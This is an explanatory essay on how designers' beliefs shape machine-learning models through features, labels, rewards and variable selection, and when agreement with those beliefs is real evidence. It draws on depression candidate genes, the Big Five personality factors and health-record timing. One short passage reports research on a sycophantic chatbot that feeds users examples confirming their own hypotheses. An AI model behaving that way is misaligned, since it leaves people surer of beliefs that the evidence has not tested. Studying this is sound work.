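# How designers' beliefs enter a model's features, rewards and rubrics, and when its agreement with them is evidence

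## When a model's agreement with its designers is evidence

A machine-learning model finds patterns in recorded examples and uses them to predict new cases or choose actions. Its designers first decide which facts about each case the model receives, which answers it learns to reproduce and what counts as success. They make these decisions in light of what they already believe about the subject. When the finished model gives the answer they expected, they may treat it as a second opinion. Whether it is one depends on how far those decisions allowed the model to give a different answer.

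In a hypothetical case, a team of researchers believes that poverty causes pupils to drop out of school. The team builds a model from the records of several thousand pupils, using six measures of poverty (household income, free school meals, parents' unemployment, rent arrears, overcrowding at home and the neighbourhood's deprivation score) and little else besides age and sex. The model predicts dropout fairly well and identifies poverty as the main cause. The team announces that machine learning has confirmed its view.

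That announcement combines three questions: whether the model predicts well, whether its output supports the team's belief, and whether the output adds anything to what the team put in. The answers can differ. The model could predict well even if poverty caused no dropout, because poor pupils may also have longer journeys, more illness and worse-staffed schools, and low income would then identify pupils who were leaving for those other reasons. The output could also add something without supporting the belief. If rent arrears predicted dropout far better than income did, the team would learn something new about kinds of poverty, but not whether poverty explains dropout better than other causes do. And the output could fit the belief perfectly but add nothing, if the team had picked the six measures because earlier studies of the same pupils linked them to dropout.

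The designers' *prior* is what they believe about the answer before they see any output. A *feature* is a measured quantity given to a model as input, such as household income. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, describe making features as combining statistical technique with background knowledge, so beliefs about the subject can enter at this step. A *label* is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, here "dropped out" or "stayed". Somebody had to decide how to label a pupil who moved abroad. Other systems learn from a score, the *reward*, and training pushes them towards whatever raises it. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer, such as its evidence and style. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, such as days of attendance for a school that wants engaged pupils.

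### What one agreement is worth

Whether the output supports the belief is a question with an exact form. Let H be the belief that poverty is the main driver of dropout, and let R be the result that the model names poverty. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of R if H is true, divided by the probability of R if H is false. Bayes' theorem uses it to update the odds:

odds of H after R = odds of H before R × P(R if H is true) / P(R if H is false)

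Suppose the team starts with a probability of 0.5 for H, or odds of 1 to 1. If H is true, a model with six measures of poverty will point to poverty with probability 0.95, say. If H is false, it will still do so with probability 0.90, because the six measures reflect the effects of whatever the team left out and the model has few other features that could account for those effects. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the team's probability for H should rise from 0.50 to 0.51.

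Suppose the team now adds distance to school, illness, grades, bullying, staff turnover and changes of address to the inputs. If H is true, the model ranks poverty first with probability 0.80, which is lower than before because a rival feature will sometimes rank first by chance. If H is false, the probability drops to 0.10. The ratio is 8, which raises the belief in H to 0.89. The team would need 39 independent agreeing results to reach the same belief with the closed design.

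The open design is also more likely to produce evidence against the team's belief. With a prior of 0.5, the open model will fail to name poverty 55 times in 100, and the belief then falls to 0.18. The closed model will fail to name it fewer than 8 times in 100. When it does, the belief falls to 0.33, a larger change than the closed model's agreement would produce.

These probabilities are made up, but a real team can estimate its own by simulating pupils, fixing their reasons for leaving in advance, and running the whole procedure on them. The 0.90 is the figure that weakens the agreement as evidence, and no measure of the model's accuracy includes it.

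### What a second model adds

Suppose a second group builds a model with open inputs, and it also identifies poverty. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model's ratio of 8 multiplies the odds again, raising them to 64 to 1 and the belief to 0.98. But if the second group downloaded the first team's table of pupils and features, anything in the table that misled the first model will very likely mislead the second. Given the first agreement, the probability of the second might then be 0.98 if H is true and 0.96 if H is false. The ratio is 1.02, and the belief stays at 0.89.

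Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this kind of overlap among ten language models acting as *judges*, which decide which of two answers is better. On questions with trusted answers, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. By a standard formula, n judges with average error correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5. Three of the strongest models, from three different companies, had a correlation of 0.56, so their agreement provided only as much evidence as roughly 1.4 independent judges, though their majority vote was right 93% of the time on one of the two test sets. On that test set, adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8.

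A team cannot always see such overlap from outside. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

In the most extreme case, the source of the evidence draws on the belief itself. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out what happens to a perfectly rational person who states a hypothesis, receives examples generated from it, and mistakes them for examples from the world. Each person grows steadily surer of the hypothesis they stated, although the average belief across many such people stays the same. They then asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. When the chatbot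 showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% when it behaved as it does by default.

A similar loop can arise when scientists train a model to imitate a physical simulation, which already contains their theory. *Position* (2024), a paper on machine learning in the natural sciences, argues that such models amplify confirmation bias.

### Severe tests

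The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2018) states the same worry as a minimum condition on evidence, the *severity requirement*. If a method was "practically guaranteed" to agree with a claim, and had little or no capability of finding flaws in it, the agreement is "bad evidence, no test". *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) splits the requirement in two. The data must agree with the claim, and it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. The closed dropout model meets the first condition but fails the second, because a false belief had only a 0.10 chance of being caught, compared with 0.90 in the open model.

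Designers can also make a test less severe after they have built the model. Mayo's example is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, which relied on a model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would work on a given tumour. More than 100 patients signed up. A whistleblower had objected that the developers, when checking the model, kept only the samples that fitted it best and threw out over half of the originals. When two researchers at another cancer centre repeated the analysis with the training and test data kept apart, the predictions did no better than chance.

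Mayo does not think the likelihood ratio is enough to capture this, though many Bayesian statisticians disagree. One objection in *Severe Testing* is that the ratio, as Bayesians commonly use it in tests, depends only on how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses, and not on how many other hypotheses or analyses the researchers tried before reaching their result. Another is that the two hypotheses may leave out most of the possibilities. After a single white swan is observed, the likelihood ratio of "90% of swans are white" to "all swans are black" is infinite, yet the observation does very little to rule out the possibility that only 30% are white.

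Defining R and H carefully partly answers both points in the dropout case. R must be the event that this team, working as it did, ended up reporting poverty. If the team ran twenty models and would have published whichever one pointed to poverty, R is close to certain whether H is true or false, and the ratio falls towards 1. "H is false" must cover every rival cause, so the 0.10 is an average over them. The open model may be very good at showing that the belief is false if the real cause is distance to school, but useless if nobody recorded the real cause. It is still disputed whether a ratio defined this broadly can replace severity, but the two approaches agree on the closed model.

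### Theory-laden observation

A defender of the closed model might answer that all evidence reflects the beliefs of the people who collect it. This answer draws on a respectable thesis from the late 1950s and early 1960s, when Norwood Hanson, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that observation is *theory-laden*, meaning that what scientists notice, how they describe it and what they take it to show all depend on theories they already hold. Even a thermometer reading is evidence for or against a fever only if one accepts some theory of how thermometers work.

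The thesis still allows some evidence to be better than other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) distinguishes assumptions that guarantee a result from those that don't. When Robert Millikan used oil drops to measure the charge of the electron, he assumed that charge comes in fixed units, but his experiment could have produced measurements that fitted no fixed unit. The entry contrasts this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Researchers who assume that divorce is bad for families may ask divorced people only about the harm it did them, and so never learn whether anyone's life improved. Anderson calls such research "rigged in advance". A feature list with six measures of poverty and no measure of illness has the same flaw.

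### Why a model needs assumptions

A team cannot avoid the problem by giving the model no beliefs at all, though some writers have hoped that machine learning would free science from theory in this way. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show why with a counting argument in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose an unknown rule sends each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and a learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. But 19^16 rules fit those three observations, and exactly 19^15 of them send 0 to each of the nineteen possible values. For example, the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 fits all three observations but sends 0 to 9. A learner that begins by treating all rules alike therefore learns nothing about where 0 goes. Past experience cannot supply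 the missing preference either, because "what worked on earlier problems will work on the next" is itself a guess about unseen cases, and the same count applies to it.

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that we should not conclude from them that all learning methods are equally good, because that conclusion rests on giving every possible world the same weight, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. On their account, many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate hypotheses that people choose, and mathematicians can prove that a method does well relative to that set.

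How much designers need to build into a model is less clear. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a general preference for simple patterns is enough when the data are simple. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that building human ideas about a subject into a system is not worthwhile in the long run. In image recognition, for instance, networks with few built-in assumptions greatly outperformed systems that relied on hand-designed features. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the preference for simplicity is a substantive assumption too, and suggests that it may work partly because of how people classify the world and collect data about it. Even a very general learner can learn only from the variables that people chose to record.

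The designers' beliefs will be in the model somewhere, but some beliefs leave more open than others. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, notes that a learner that rules out some hypotheses from the start can never discover that it was wrong to do so, however much it observes. A preference for simple patterns leaves both poverty and illness as possible causes of dropout, but a feature list without illness rules illness out, even if the records of a million more pupils are added. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, warns that researchers who think their methods are theory-free are especially likely to mistake their own modelling choices for discoveries.

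None of this is a reason to keep expert knowledge out of a model. *The importance of expert knowledge in big data and machine learning* (Hansen and Quinon, 2023) traces how much of it went into AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its designers trained it on structures that biologists had collected over fifty years and shaped the network around what they knew of physics and evolution. The organisers of a 2020 competition then compared its predictions with structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Mistaken beliefs about proteins could have shown up there as wrong shapes, but AlphaFold beat its competitors by a wide margin. Philosophers call such evidence *use-novel* because it played no part in building the model.

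Their other case is a network that learned to recognise skin cancer from about 130,000 images. Dermatologists had labelled the images, and the researchers used a medical taxonomy to sort them into 757 classes. On new images the network did about as well as dermatologists. This is good evidence that the classes look different enough to tell apart, but hardly evidence that medicine has drawn the boundaries between them correctly, since the network could only choose among those 757 classes.

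## Choosing the variables a model may use

When designers leave out a variable that affects the outcome, a model attributes part of its effect to any remaining variables that correlate with it. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*, and they can calculate its size exactly for a simple linear model.

Suppose the outcome y is the number of school days a pupil misses, x is the family's poverty and z is the pupil's ill health. The true relationship is

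y = βx + γz + noise

where β is the effect of poverty, γ is the effect of illness, and the noise has nothing to do with either. Poorer pupils are ill more often, so x predicts part of z, and we can write z = δx + a remainder unrelated to x. A team that never recorded illness has to fit y to x alone. Substituting the second equation into the first gives y = (β + γδ)x plus terms unrelated to x, so with enough data the model will report

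effect of x = β + γδ

Suppose poverty has no effect (β = 0) and illness has an effect of 1 (γ = 1). Let x, z and the noise each have a variance of 1, and let x and z correlate at 0.6, so δ is also 0.6. The model's estimated effect of poverty is then 0.6. The variance of y is 2, half from illness and half from noise, and poverty appears to explain 0.6² = 0.36 of it, or 18%. If the team had also recorded illness, the estimated effects would have been 0 for poverty and 1 for illness, and the model would have explained 50% of the variance.

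Collecting data on more pupils doesn't remove the bias. With 1,000 pupils the standard error of the 0.6 is about 0.04, and with 100,000 it is about 0.004, so the team only becomes more certain of the wrong number. Adding more measures of poverty makes the problem worse in one respect, because the model fits better even though none of the measures has any effect. Suppose the team has six, each correlating at 0.6 with illness and related to the others only through illness. Together they explain 39% of the variation in absence, compared with the 50% that illness would explain. The bias can also hide a real cause. If poverty had a true effect of 0.6 and z reduced absence, with an effect of −1, the two terms would cancel and the estimated effect of poverty would be zero.

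Adding the missing variable fully fixes the problem only if the team measures it well. If half the variation in the illness records is error, a model given both variables gives poverty a weight of 0.37 and illness a weight of 0.39. Poverty still looks nearly as important as illness because it carries information about illness that the records lack.

So far, illness and poverty have only been correlated. But suppose that poverty makes pupils ill, and illness then keeps them at home. The data would look exactly the same, so the team couldn't tell the two cases apart however much it measured. Yet the 0.6 would now be correct as the total effect of poverty, and anyone who took the 0 in the model that includes illness to mean that poverty doesn't matter would be wrong. Whether to include illness depends on what the team believes about the direction of cause, which is one reason teams given the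 same dataset can report different effects.

### Candidate genes for depression

Choosing variables on theoretical grounds can also mislead researchers, because if they examine only the variables they have a theory about, they never find out how well an arbitrary variable would have done. Psychiatric geneticists were in this position for about twenty-five years.

From the 1990s, researchers looked for common genetic variants that make people prone to depression. They could not yet read the whole genome cheaply, so they picked a few genes with a plausible biological role. The favourite was SLC6A4, which helps transport serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain that many psychiatrists thought was central to depression. Early studies reported associations, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. In the early 2000s, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed that the results varied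 because the short version of the SLC6A4 variant raised the risk of depression mainly in people who had been through stressful events. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018, and many other groups began to look for such gene-by-environment interactions.

Border, Johnson, Evans and colleagues (2019) tested this literature as a whole in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*. They searched for every gene that at least ten depression papers had studied and found 18. They publicly registered their main analyses in advance so that they could not choose among results afterwards. They tested the best-known variants in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, using several definitions of depression, from a lifetime diagnosis to the severity of current symptoms. They also checked whether childhood trauma, adult trauma, recent trauma or economic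 hardship changed the effect of any variant.

Only one of the 16 variants passed the deliberately lenient threshold, on one measure of depression, and each copy lowered the symptom score by about 2%. None of the interactions passed. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than the other genes in the genome. One of them, DRD2, was associated with diagnosis in one large dataset but not in the other, the UK Biobank.

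The earlier studies lacked this comparison with other genes, which serves the same purpose as adding distance to school and illness to the dropout model. The study also showed that its methods could detect genetic effects that exist. Border and colleagues took the 16 strongest associations from a search of the whole genome, which used no biological theory, and looked for them again in the UK Biobank. Three passed the test, within the range of two to seven they had expected given how tiny these effects are.

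Small samples and selective publication help explain why so many studies agreed with a belief that was probably false. Border and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the strongest single signal that genome-wide research had found for depression. In a review of 103 gene-by-environment studies from 2000 to 2009, the median sample was 345. Studies that small rarely detect a real effect of that size, so a large share of their positive results will be due to chance. In the same review, 96% of first reports were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempts at replication. If most of the hypotheses were false, then about 96% of the first reports on false hypotheses were positive. The likelihood ratio of a positive first report could then be at most 1/0.96, or 1.04, which is even less than the closed dropout model provides.

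Matthew Keller, the senior author, says in a CU Boulder news release, *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?*, that geneticists had known for years that the approach was flawed, but that hopeful researchers in other fields, including psychology, kept publishing. The paper does treat the genes as defensible choices, though, given what people knew in the 1990s. Depression can still be heritable despite these results, because thousands of variants seem to contribute to it, each by a very small amount.

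Vrshek-Schallhorn and colleagues, who study stress, rejected this verdict in *Large Sample Sizes Cannot Compensate for Mismeasured Environments in Gene-by-Environment Research*. They objected that Border and colleagues had measured hardship with a few yes-or-no questionnaire items. Specialists prefer a long interview, in which an investigator establishes what happened and when, and rates how severe it was separately from how upset the person became. By one estimate, questionnaires capture only 16% of the variance in interview measures. A huge sample averages out random error but not systematic error. They added that different kinds of stress are nearly unrelated and may interact with the same genetic variant in opposite directions. A break-up might bring out a genetic effect that a financial loss reverses, and adding the two together in one questionnaire score would hide the effect.

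Some evidence appears to favour them. *Interaction between stress and the BDNF Val66Met polymorphism in depression*, a meta-analysis of studies of another candidate gene, found that most of the positive studies had used interviews or questionnaires given by a researcher, while most of the negative studies had used self-report checklists. But a meta-analysis is affected by any bias in which studies were published. Interviews are expensive, so studies that use them are often small, and the same pattern would appear if mainly the positive ones were published.

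In reply, *Measurement Error Cannot Account for Failed Replications of Historic Candidate Gene-by-Environment Hypotheses* (2019) reported a simulation using the critics' own figure, in which the recorded measures of stress and depression each captured only 16% of the variance in the true ones. Even then, Border and colleagues' study would have had a better than 90% chance of detecting an interaction that was modest by the standards of the candidate-gene literature. They also noted that every one of their stress measures had a strong effect on depression. Measures too poor to detect the interaction should have struggled to detect this effect too. In the original paper, childhood trauma multiplied the odds of a lifetime diagnosis of depression by 1.66, whereas the interaction between trauma and the serotonin variant multiplied them by 0.99, which is almost no change.

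Border and colleagues argue that effects running in opposite directions would nearly always leave some trace. Unless the effects cancel exactly, the variant will have an average effect, and even if they do, people with different versions of the gene should still differ in how widely their depression scores spread. Border and colleagues found neither an average effect nor a difference in spread.

This seems to rule out effects as large as the early papers reported. A small interaction with one narrow kind of stress is harder to rule out, but the early studies could not have detected that either. Border and colleagues also note that the hypothesis changed from a direct effect in the 1990s to an effect under stress in the 2000s, and then to an effect under particular kinds of stress measured in a particular way. Each revision may be reasonable on its own, but together they made the belief in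 these genes steadily harder to test.

### How questionnaire items shape factors

In these examples the researchers had an outcome to predict. Psychologists also use statistics to discover structure, such as how many basic dimensions human personality has. Their main tool is *factor analysis*, which looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many measurements.

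The researcher first chooses a list of items, such as "talkative", "tidy" and "anxious", and a few hundred people rate themselves or somebody else on each. A computer calculates the correlation between every pair of items. It then finds the weighted sum of items that accounts for the most variance, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. The researcher decides how many of these sums, called factors, to keep, rotates them so that each lines up with a recognisable group of items, and names them.

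The list of items largely determines which factors an analysis can find. In the version of factor analysis known as principal components, the size of a factor is the amount of variance it captures, and each item contributes 1 to the total. A group of k items that correlate at r with one another, and not at all with anything else, gives a factor of size 1 + (k − 1)r. If a questionnaire has four items about sociability, four about tidiness and one about religion, and r is 0.5, sociability and tidiness each produce a factor of size 2.5. The religion item produces a factor of size 1, no more than the item contributed, and the usual rules would discard it. If the designer adds "devout", "pious" and "prayerful", religion also becomes a factor of size 2.5, and the analysis finds three dimensions of personality instead of two, even though the respondents are the same.

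The choice of items also influences where the factors lie. Suppose people differ along just two dimensions, so that every trait word is a direction on a compass and words pointing in similar directions correlate strongly. If the words are spread evenly around the compass, the analysis can show that there are two dimensions, but axes running north and east fit no better than axes running north-east and south-east. If a researcher then keeps only the words near north and near east, every later analysis of those words will place the axes there, just as it would have placed them on the diagonals if the researcher had kept the words near those instead.

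Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, show that both things happened in the history of the best-known list of personality dimensions. The "Big Five" are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and a fifth that psychologists call intellect, culture or openness. The list goes back to the 1940s, when Raymond Cattell condensed a dictionary list of thousands of personality terms into 35 variables. Cattell thought these contained about a dozen factors, but other researchers who reanalysed them found five. In 1963 Warren Norman chose 20 of the 35, the four purest markers of each factor, and left out the words that lay between the clusters. Many later studies used his 20 variables, so they tended to find the factors in the same positions.

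The fifth factor used to be called "culture" because researchers named it from a list of variables that no longer included intelligence. Cattell had replaced ratings of intelligence with an intelligence test, and later studies dropped the test. When Peabody and Goldberg used a list that included intelligence ratings, the factor was plainly about intellect.

### The dispute over the Big Five

Jack Block, a personality psychologist at Berkeley, argued in a 1995 article, *A Contrarian View of the Five-Factor Approach to Personality Description*, that unrecognised constraints on the choice of variables might have shaped the "discovery" of five factors. If researchers pick items that represent five dimensions well and drop those that fit badly, the five dimensions they then find are a result of that selection.

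Costa and McCrae (1995), in *Solid ground in the wetlands of personality*, replied that Block had overlooked both the usefulness of a common classification of traits and the research designed to test the five-factor hypothesis. They were not neutral, since they had written the NEO-PI-R, the best-known questionnaire built on the five factors. But they also said that support for the model went well beyond dictionary words and questionnaires like theirs. Some of it came from the California Q-Set, a collection of statements about personality that Block had developed without the five factors in mind. In 1986 they and Catherine Busch had analysed the Q-Set and found factors much like the Big Five, which is use-novel evidence for the five factors.

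Peabody and Goldberg's own results also count against the simplest version of Block's charge. They wanted a list that represented ordinary English trait words rather than any particular theory, so they grouped 571 terms by meaning and turned the groups into 57 pairs of opposites. People then used these scales to describe themselves, someone they liked and someone they disliked. Versions of the Big Five appeared every time, so Norman's selection can't be the whole explanation.

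Another part of the same study makes it less clear that the factors describe people. Some judges rated only how similar the words were in meaning, not any person, and their ratings also produced the Big Five, plus a factor for moral values. On an index where 1 is a perfect match, these factors matched those from ratings of people at about 0.75 on average, roughly as well as two sets of ratings of people matched each other. The match alone can't show which of two explanations is right. One is that people who describe a friend as warm also call the friend kind partly because the words have similar meanings. Peabody and Goldberg prefer the opposite explanation, that our ideas about which traits go together are a simplified picture of how they really do.

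The most direct way to test the charge is to vary the items on purpose. Saucier (1997), in *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, asked students and local residents how often they came across each of some 3,400 English adjectives for describing people, and kept the 500 most familiar. Fifteen judges sorted these into lasting dispositions ("creative", "stubborn"), temporary states ("anxious", "busy"), social evaluations ("admirable", "wonderful") and physical appearance ("tall", "skinny"). Seven hundred adults rated themselves on all 500, and 201 students each rated an acquaintance.

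Saucier could then analyse the same people's answers repeatedly, leaving in different words each time and extracting from two to ten factors. To see which solutions were reliable, he measured how consistent the factors were between random halves of the word list, and between self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings. A score of 1 would be perfect, and the average of the two measures for solutions with three, five and seven factors was as follows.

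| Words included | Three factors | Five factors | Seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 455, without physical appearance | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 252 broad dispositions | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 239 dispositions and states | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

When the list contained only dispositions, or dispositions and states, the five-factor solution was recognisably the Big Five, and adding two more factors made it less stable. With the wider lists, the seven-factor solution was at least as stable as the five-factor one. One of the two added factors was attractiveness ("beautiful", "sexy", "charming"). The other consisted of insults and other descriptions that fit very few people, such as "evil", "good-for-nothing" and "insane".

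So the choice between five and seven factors depends on whether a researcher counts "beautiful" or "evil" as a description of personality, and analyzing the ratings can't settle that. But the numbers in the table are close together, and Saucier found that the seventh factor was fragile. It disappeared from the self-ratings when he stopped correcting for some people's greater use of the ends of the rating scale. An earlier seven-factor model had a separate factor for praise words such as "outstanding" and "impressive". In Saucier's data those words split between intellect and attractiveness. The earlier studies probably included too few words about either to show the difference.

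Three broad factors appeared under nearly every choice. They resemble extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, with the content of the other two Big Five factors spread among them. Within each sample, the three-factor solutions from different word lists correlated at 0.95 or more. That figure somewhat overstates how robust the factors are, because the lists overlap heavily (the 455 words are the 500 minus 45) and a few large factors are generally easier to reproduce than many small ones. Saucier's review of earlier studies in nine languages is better evidence, because researchers had drawn up a separate word list for each language. The same three factors appeared in all nine.

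Tal Yarkoni started instead with the NEO-PI-R, a questionnaire built around five factors. *Principled failure to detect a five-factor structure* reports that, without a top-down selection of items, an analysis of individual personality items shows no systematic tendency to produce five factors, even if the items come from the NEO-PI-R. Researchers usually analyse the NEO-PI-R after adding its 240 items into 30 subscales, six for each of the five traits. This grouping is itself a decision about which items belong together, and it seems to account for much of the five-factor result. A defender of the five factors could answer that single items are noisy, and that adding them up is the normal way to bring out a pattern that noise obscures. This is a fair point about measurement, but an analysis of the subscales still can't be an independent check on the theory used to form them.

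So the many questionnaires that reproduce five factors give only modest support for that number, because most of the people who wrote them knew which factors they wanted. The Q-Set and the 57 scales are better evidence. None of the evidence on either side bears on whether scores on the five traits help predict, say, how well people do at work, which can be tested without knowing how many factors there are.

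### What experts contribute to prediction

Despite these cases, experts should still have a role in choosing variables. The classic argument for their involvement is a 1979 article by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes argued that experts are good at knowing which facts matter, and in which direction, but bad at combining them. In an "improper" linear model, the expert chooses the variables and the direction in which each one counts, and the model combines them crudely, for example by putting them all on the same scale and adding them up with equal weights.

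In one of Dawes's examples, an admissions committee at the University of Oregon rated applicants for graduate study in psychology, and its ratings correlated at 0.19 with how the faculty judged the same students some years later. An equally weighted sum of three facts from their files (test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of their undergraduate institution) correlated at 0.48 with those later judgements. In another example, doctors examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were useless for predicting how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the recorded features did predict it. Those features were themselves expert judgements, so the model still relied on what the doctors saw in the biopsies, though not on how they combined it into an overall rating.

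A small calculation shows why such crude weights work. Suppose two predictors correlate at 0.5, and the ideal formula gives the first twice the weight of the second. A sum with equal weights correlates at 0.98 with the ideal one. But if somebody gets the direction of the second predictor wrong and subtracts it, the correlation falls to 0.19. The exact weights hardly matter once the variables and their directions are right, and Dawes thought experts know which variables to use and in which direction each one counts.

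All of Dawes's predictions could be checked against actual outcomes. However, the datasets contained only variables that experts had already thought worth recording. The results can therefore show that a formula combines such variables better than an expert does, but not that experts choose variables better than a computer searching through thousands of candidates. Few people could have run such a search in 1979.

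The Fragile Families Challenge made that comparison possible. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg, Alexander Kindel and colleagues reported it in 2020 in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. They invited researchers to use data from a long-running study of American children to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The data contained 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, from birth to age nine. The organisers withheld part of the outcome data for scoring, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using complex machine learning.

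The benchmark was a regression with four variables an expert had picked. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was the outcome at age nine, or the closest measure the study had recorded. The best submissions explained only about 20% of the variation in hardship and grades, and about 5% of the variation in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than the benchmark.

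This is a good result for expert choice, since four variables predicted nearly as well as almost thirteen thousand. But it gives little support to social theory, because earlier grades are an obvious predictor of later ones, and nobody needs a theory of why families fail in order to think of using them. And since nothing predicted well, the experts could lose little accuracy by leaving variables out. The model with the omitted variable at the beginning of this section used a variable that had no effect, yet it explained 18% of the variance, close to the best result in the Challenge.

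In *Humans in the Loop* (2019), Anna Filippova, Connor Gilroy, Ridhi Kashyap and colleagues tested human choice more systematically by asking experts and laypeople which of the survey's variables would matter for each outcome. Predictions got worse when the team kept only the recommended variables, and improved only marginally when it kept all the variables and used the recommendations as scores for which ones the model should favour. They concluded that human intervention was "not obviously helpful".

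The difference between the two methods matters more than the small size of the gain. Strong enough evidence in the data can outweigh a score, but a model cannot recover a variable that somebody deleted.

### Causal features against all features

Designers often have a more principled reason for deleting variables. A model trained in one place may fail in another because it relied on a correlation that holds only in the first, and causal relationships should be more likely to hold in both. If illness keeps pupils at home, it should do so in every city, but the link between illness and poverty may be strong in one city and weak in another. On this view, designers should keep the variables they believe to be causes and discard the rest.

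Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). They assembled 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from more than one setting. For each task, they selected the features they judged to have a causal influence on the outcome. They trained some models on only those features and others on all available features, then tested both kinds in the original setting and in a new one.

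The models with all the features were more accurate than the causal models in every task, in both the old setting and the new one. The causal models' accuracy fell by no less between the two settings. Nastl and Hardt had to rely on their own judgement of what causes what, so they also checked whether misclassifying some of the features would change the finding, and it did not. Algorithms that try to discover the causes automatically either failed to run or chose features that did no better.

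The example of poverty and illness suggests why. Poverty had no effect on absence there, but without a record of illness it was the best available clue to it. Suppose a team trains a model on poverty alone in a city where poverty and illness correlate at 0.6, then uses it in a second city with the same averages and variances. Deleting poverty would leave the team with a constant guess, and the model beats that guess as long as the correlation in the second city is above 0.3, half its original value. If the correlation disappears, the model's average squared error is 2.36, compared with 2 for the constant guess, and the advocates of causal features are right. Real datasets rarely record every cause, and in the 16 tasks the correlations evidently held up well enough to be worth using.

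As with the dropout model, predicting accurately doesn't make the larger model better at identifying causes. A city that used the poverty model to decide how to reduce absence would spend money on something that has no effect.

A more recent result looks better for causal knowledge. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features automatically, guided by an approximate map of which variables cause which. When its developers artificially disturbed the data, the system's performance fell three to four times less than that of the strongest rivals, which build features from correlations. But the developers designed the disturbances to leave the causal mechanisms intact, and causal features should do better than correlational ones under that condition.

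The more informative test used Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks based on US census data. The developers trained *CAFE* on data from California and tested it on Texas and Ohio, then trained it on data from 2014 and tested it on 2018. Across these three shifts, it kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance. In two of them, one of the correlation-based systems did worse than a model that used the raw features.

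This contradicts Nastl and Hardt less than it might seem to. They compared causal features with all available features, while CAFE was compared mostly with other ways of constructing new features. CAFE also treats its causal map as a preference that the data can outweigh, much as Filippova and colleagues treated their scores. Testing whether causal knowledge adds anything would require running a system like CAFE on Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, against an ordinary model with all the raw features.

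## Features that record what experts already suspected

Experts can also put their beliefs into a model without helping to design it. When a doctor orders a blood test, the patient's record shows both the result and the doctor's decision to order it. The doctor may have made that decision because the patient looked grey or gave a confused answer, even if nobody recorded those signs. A model that uses the order as a feature can predict the illness from the doctor's suspicion, and can score very well without adding to what the doctor already knows.

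### What the timing of a test gives away

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, separated the results of lab tests from the circumstances in which doctors ordered them. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. One example is the white blood cell count, which can be abnormally high or low in people with infections or cancer. Among patients tested at four in the afternoon, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with a high one. Among patients tested at four in the morning, when doctors generally see only sick patients, 85.4% of those with a *normal* count survived.

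The gap between tests also predicted survival. When a normal count came less than a day after the previous test, 78.9% of patients survived. When at least a year had passed between tests, more than 95% survived even if the new count was abnormal.

Agniel and colleagues then compared results with timing across many kinds of test. For each kind, they fitted one model using the result and another using the hour, the weekday and the time since the last such test. Both models also used the patient's age, sex and race. For 174 kinds of test, at least one of the models did better than age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of those, the timing model did better than the result model. They kept the models simple, so adding a fuller medical history might narrow the gap. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day, so the hour doesn't only reflect doctors' decisions. An order can also be a good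 sign. Patients who had a cholesterol test were more likely to survive than others of the same age, sex and race, probably because doctors order it at routine check-ups.

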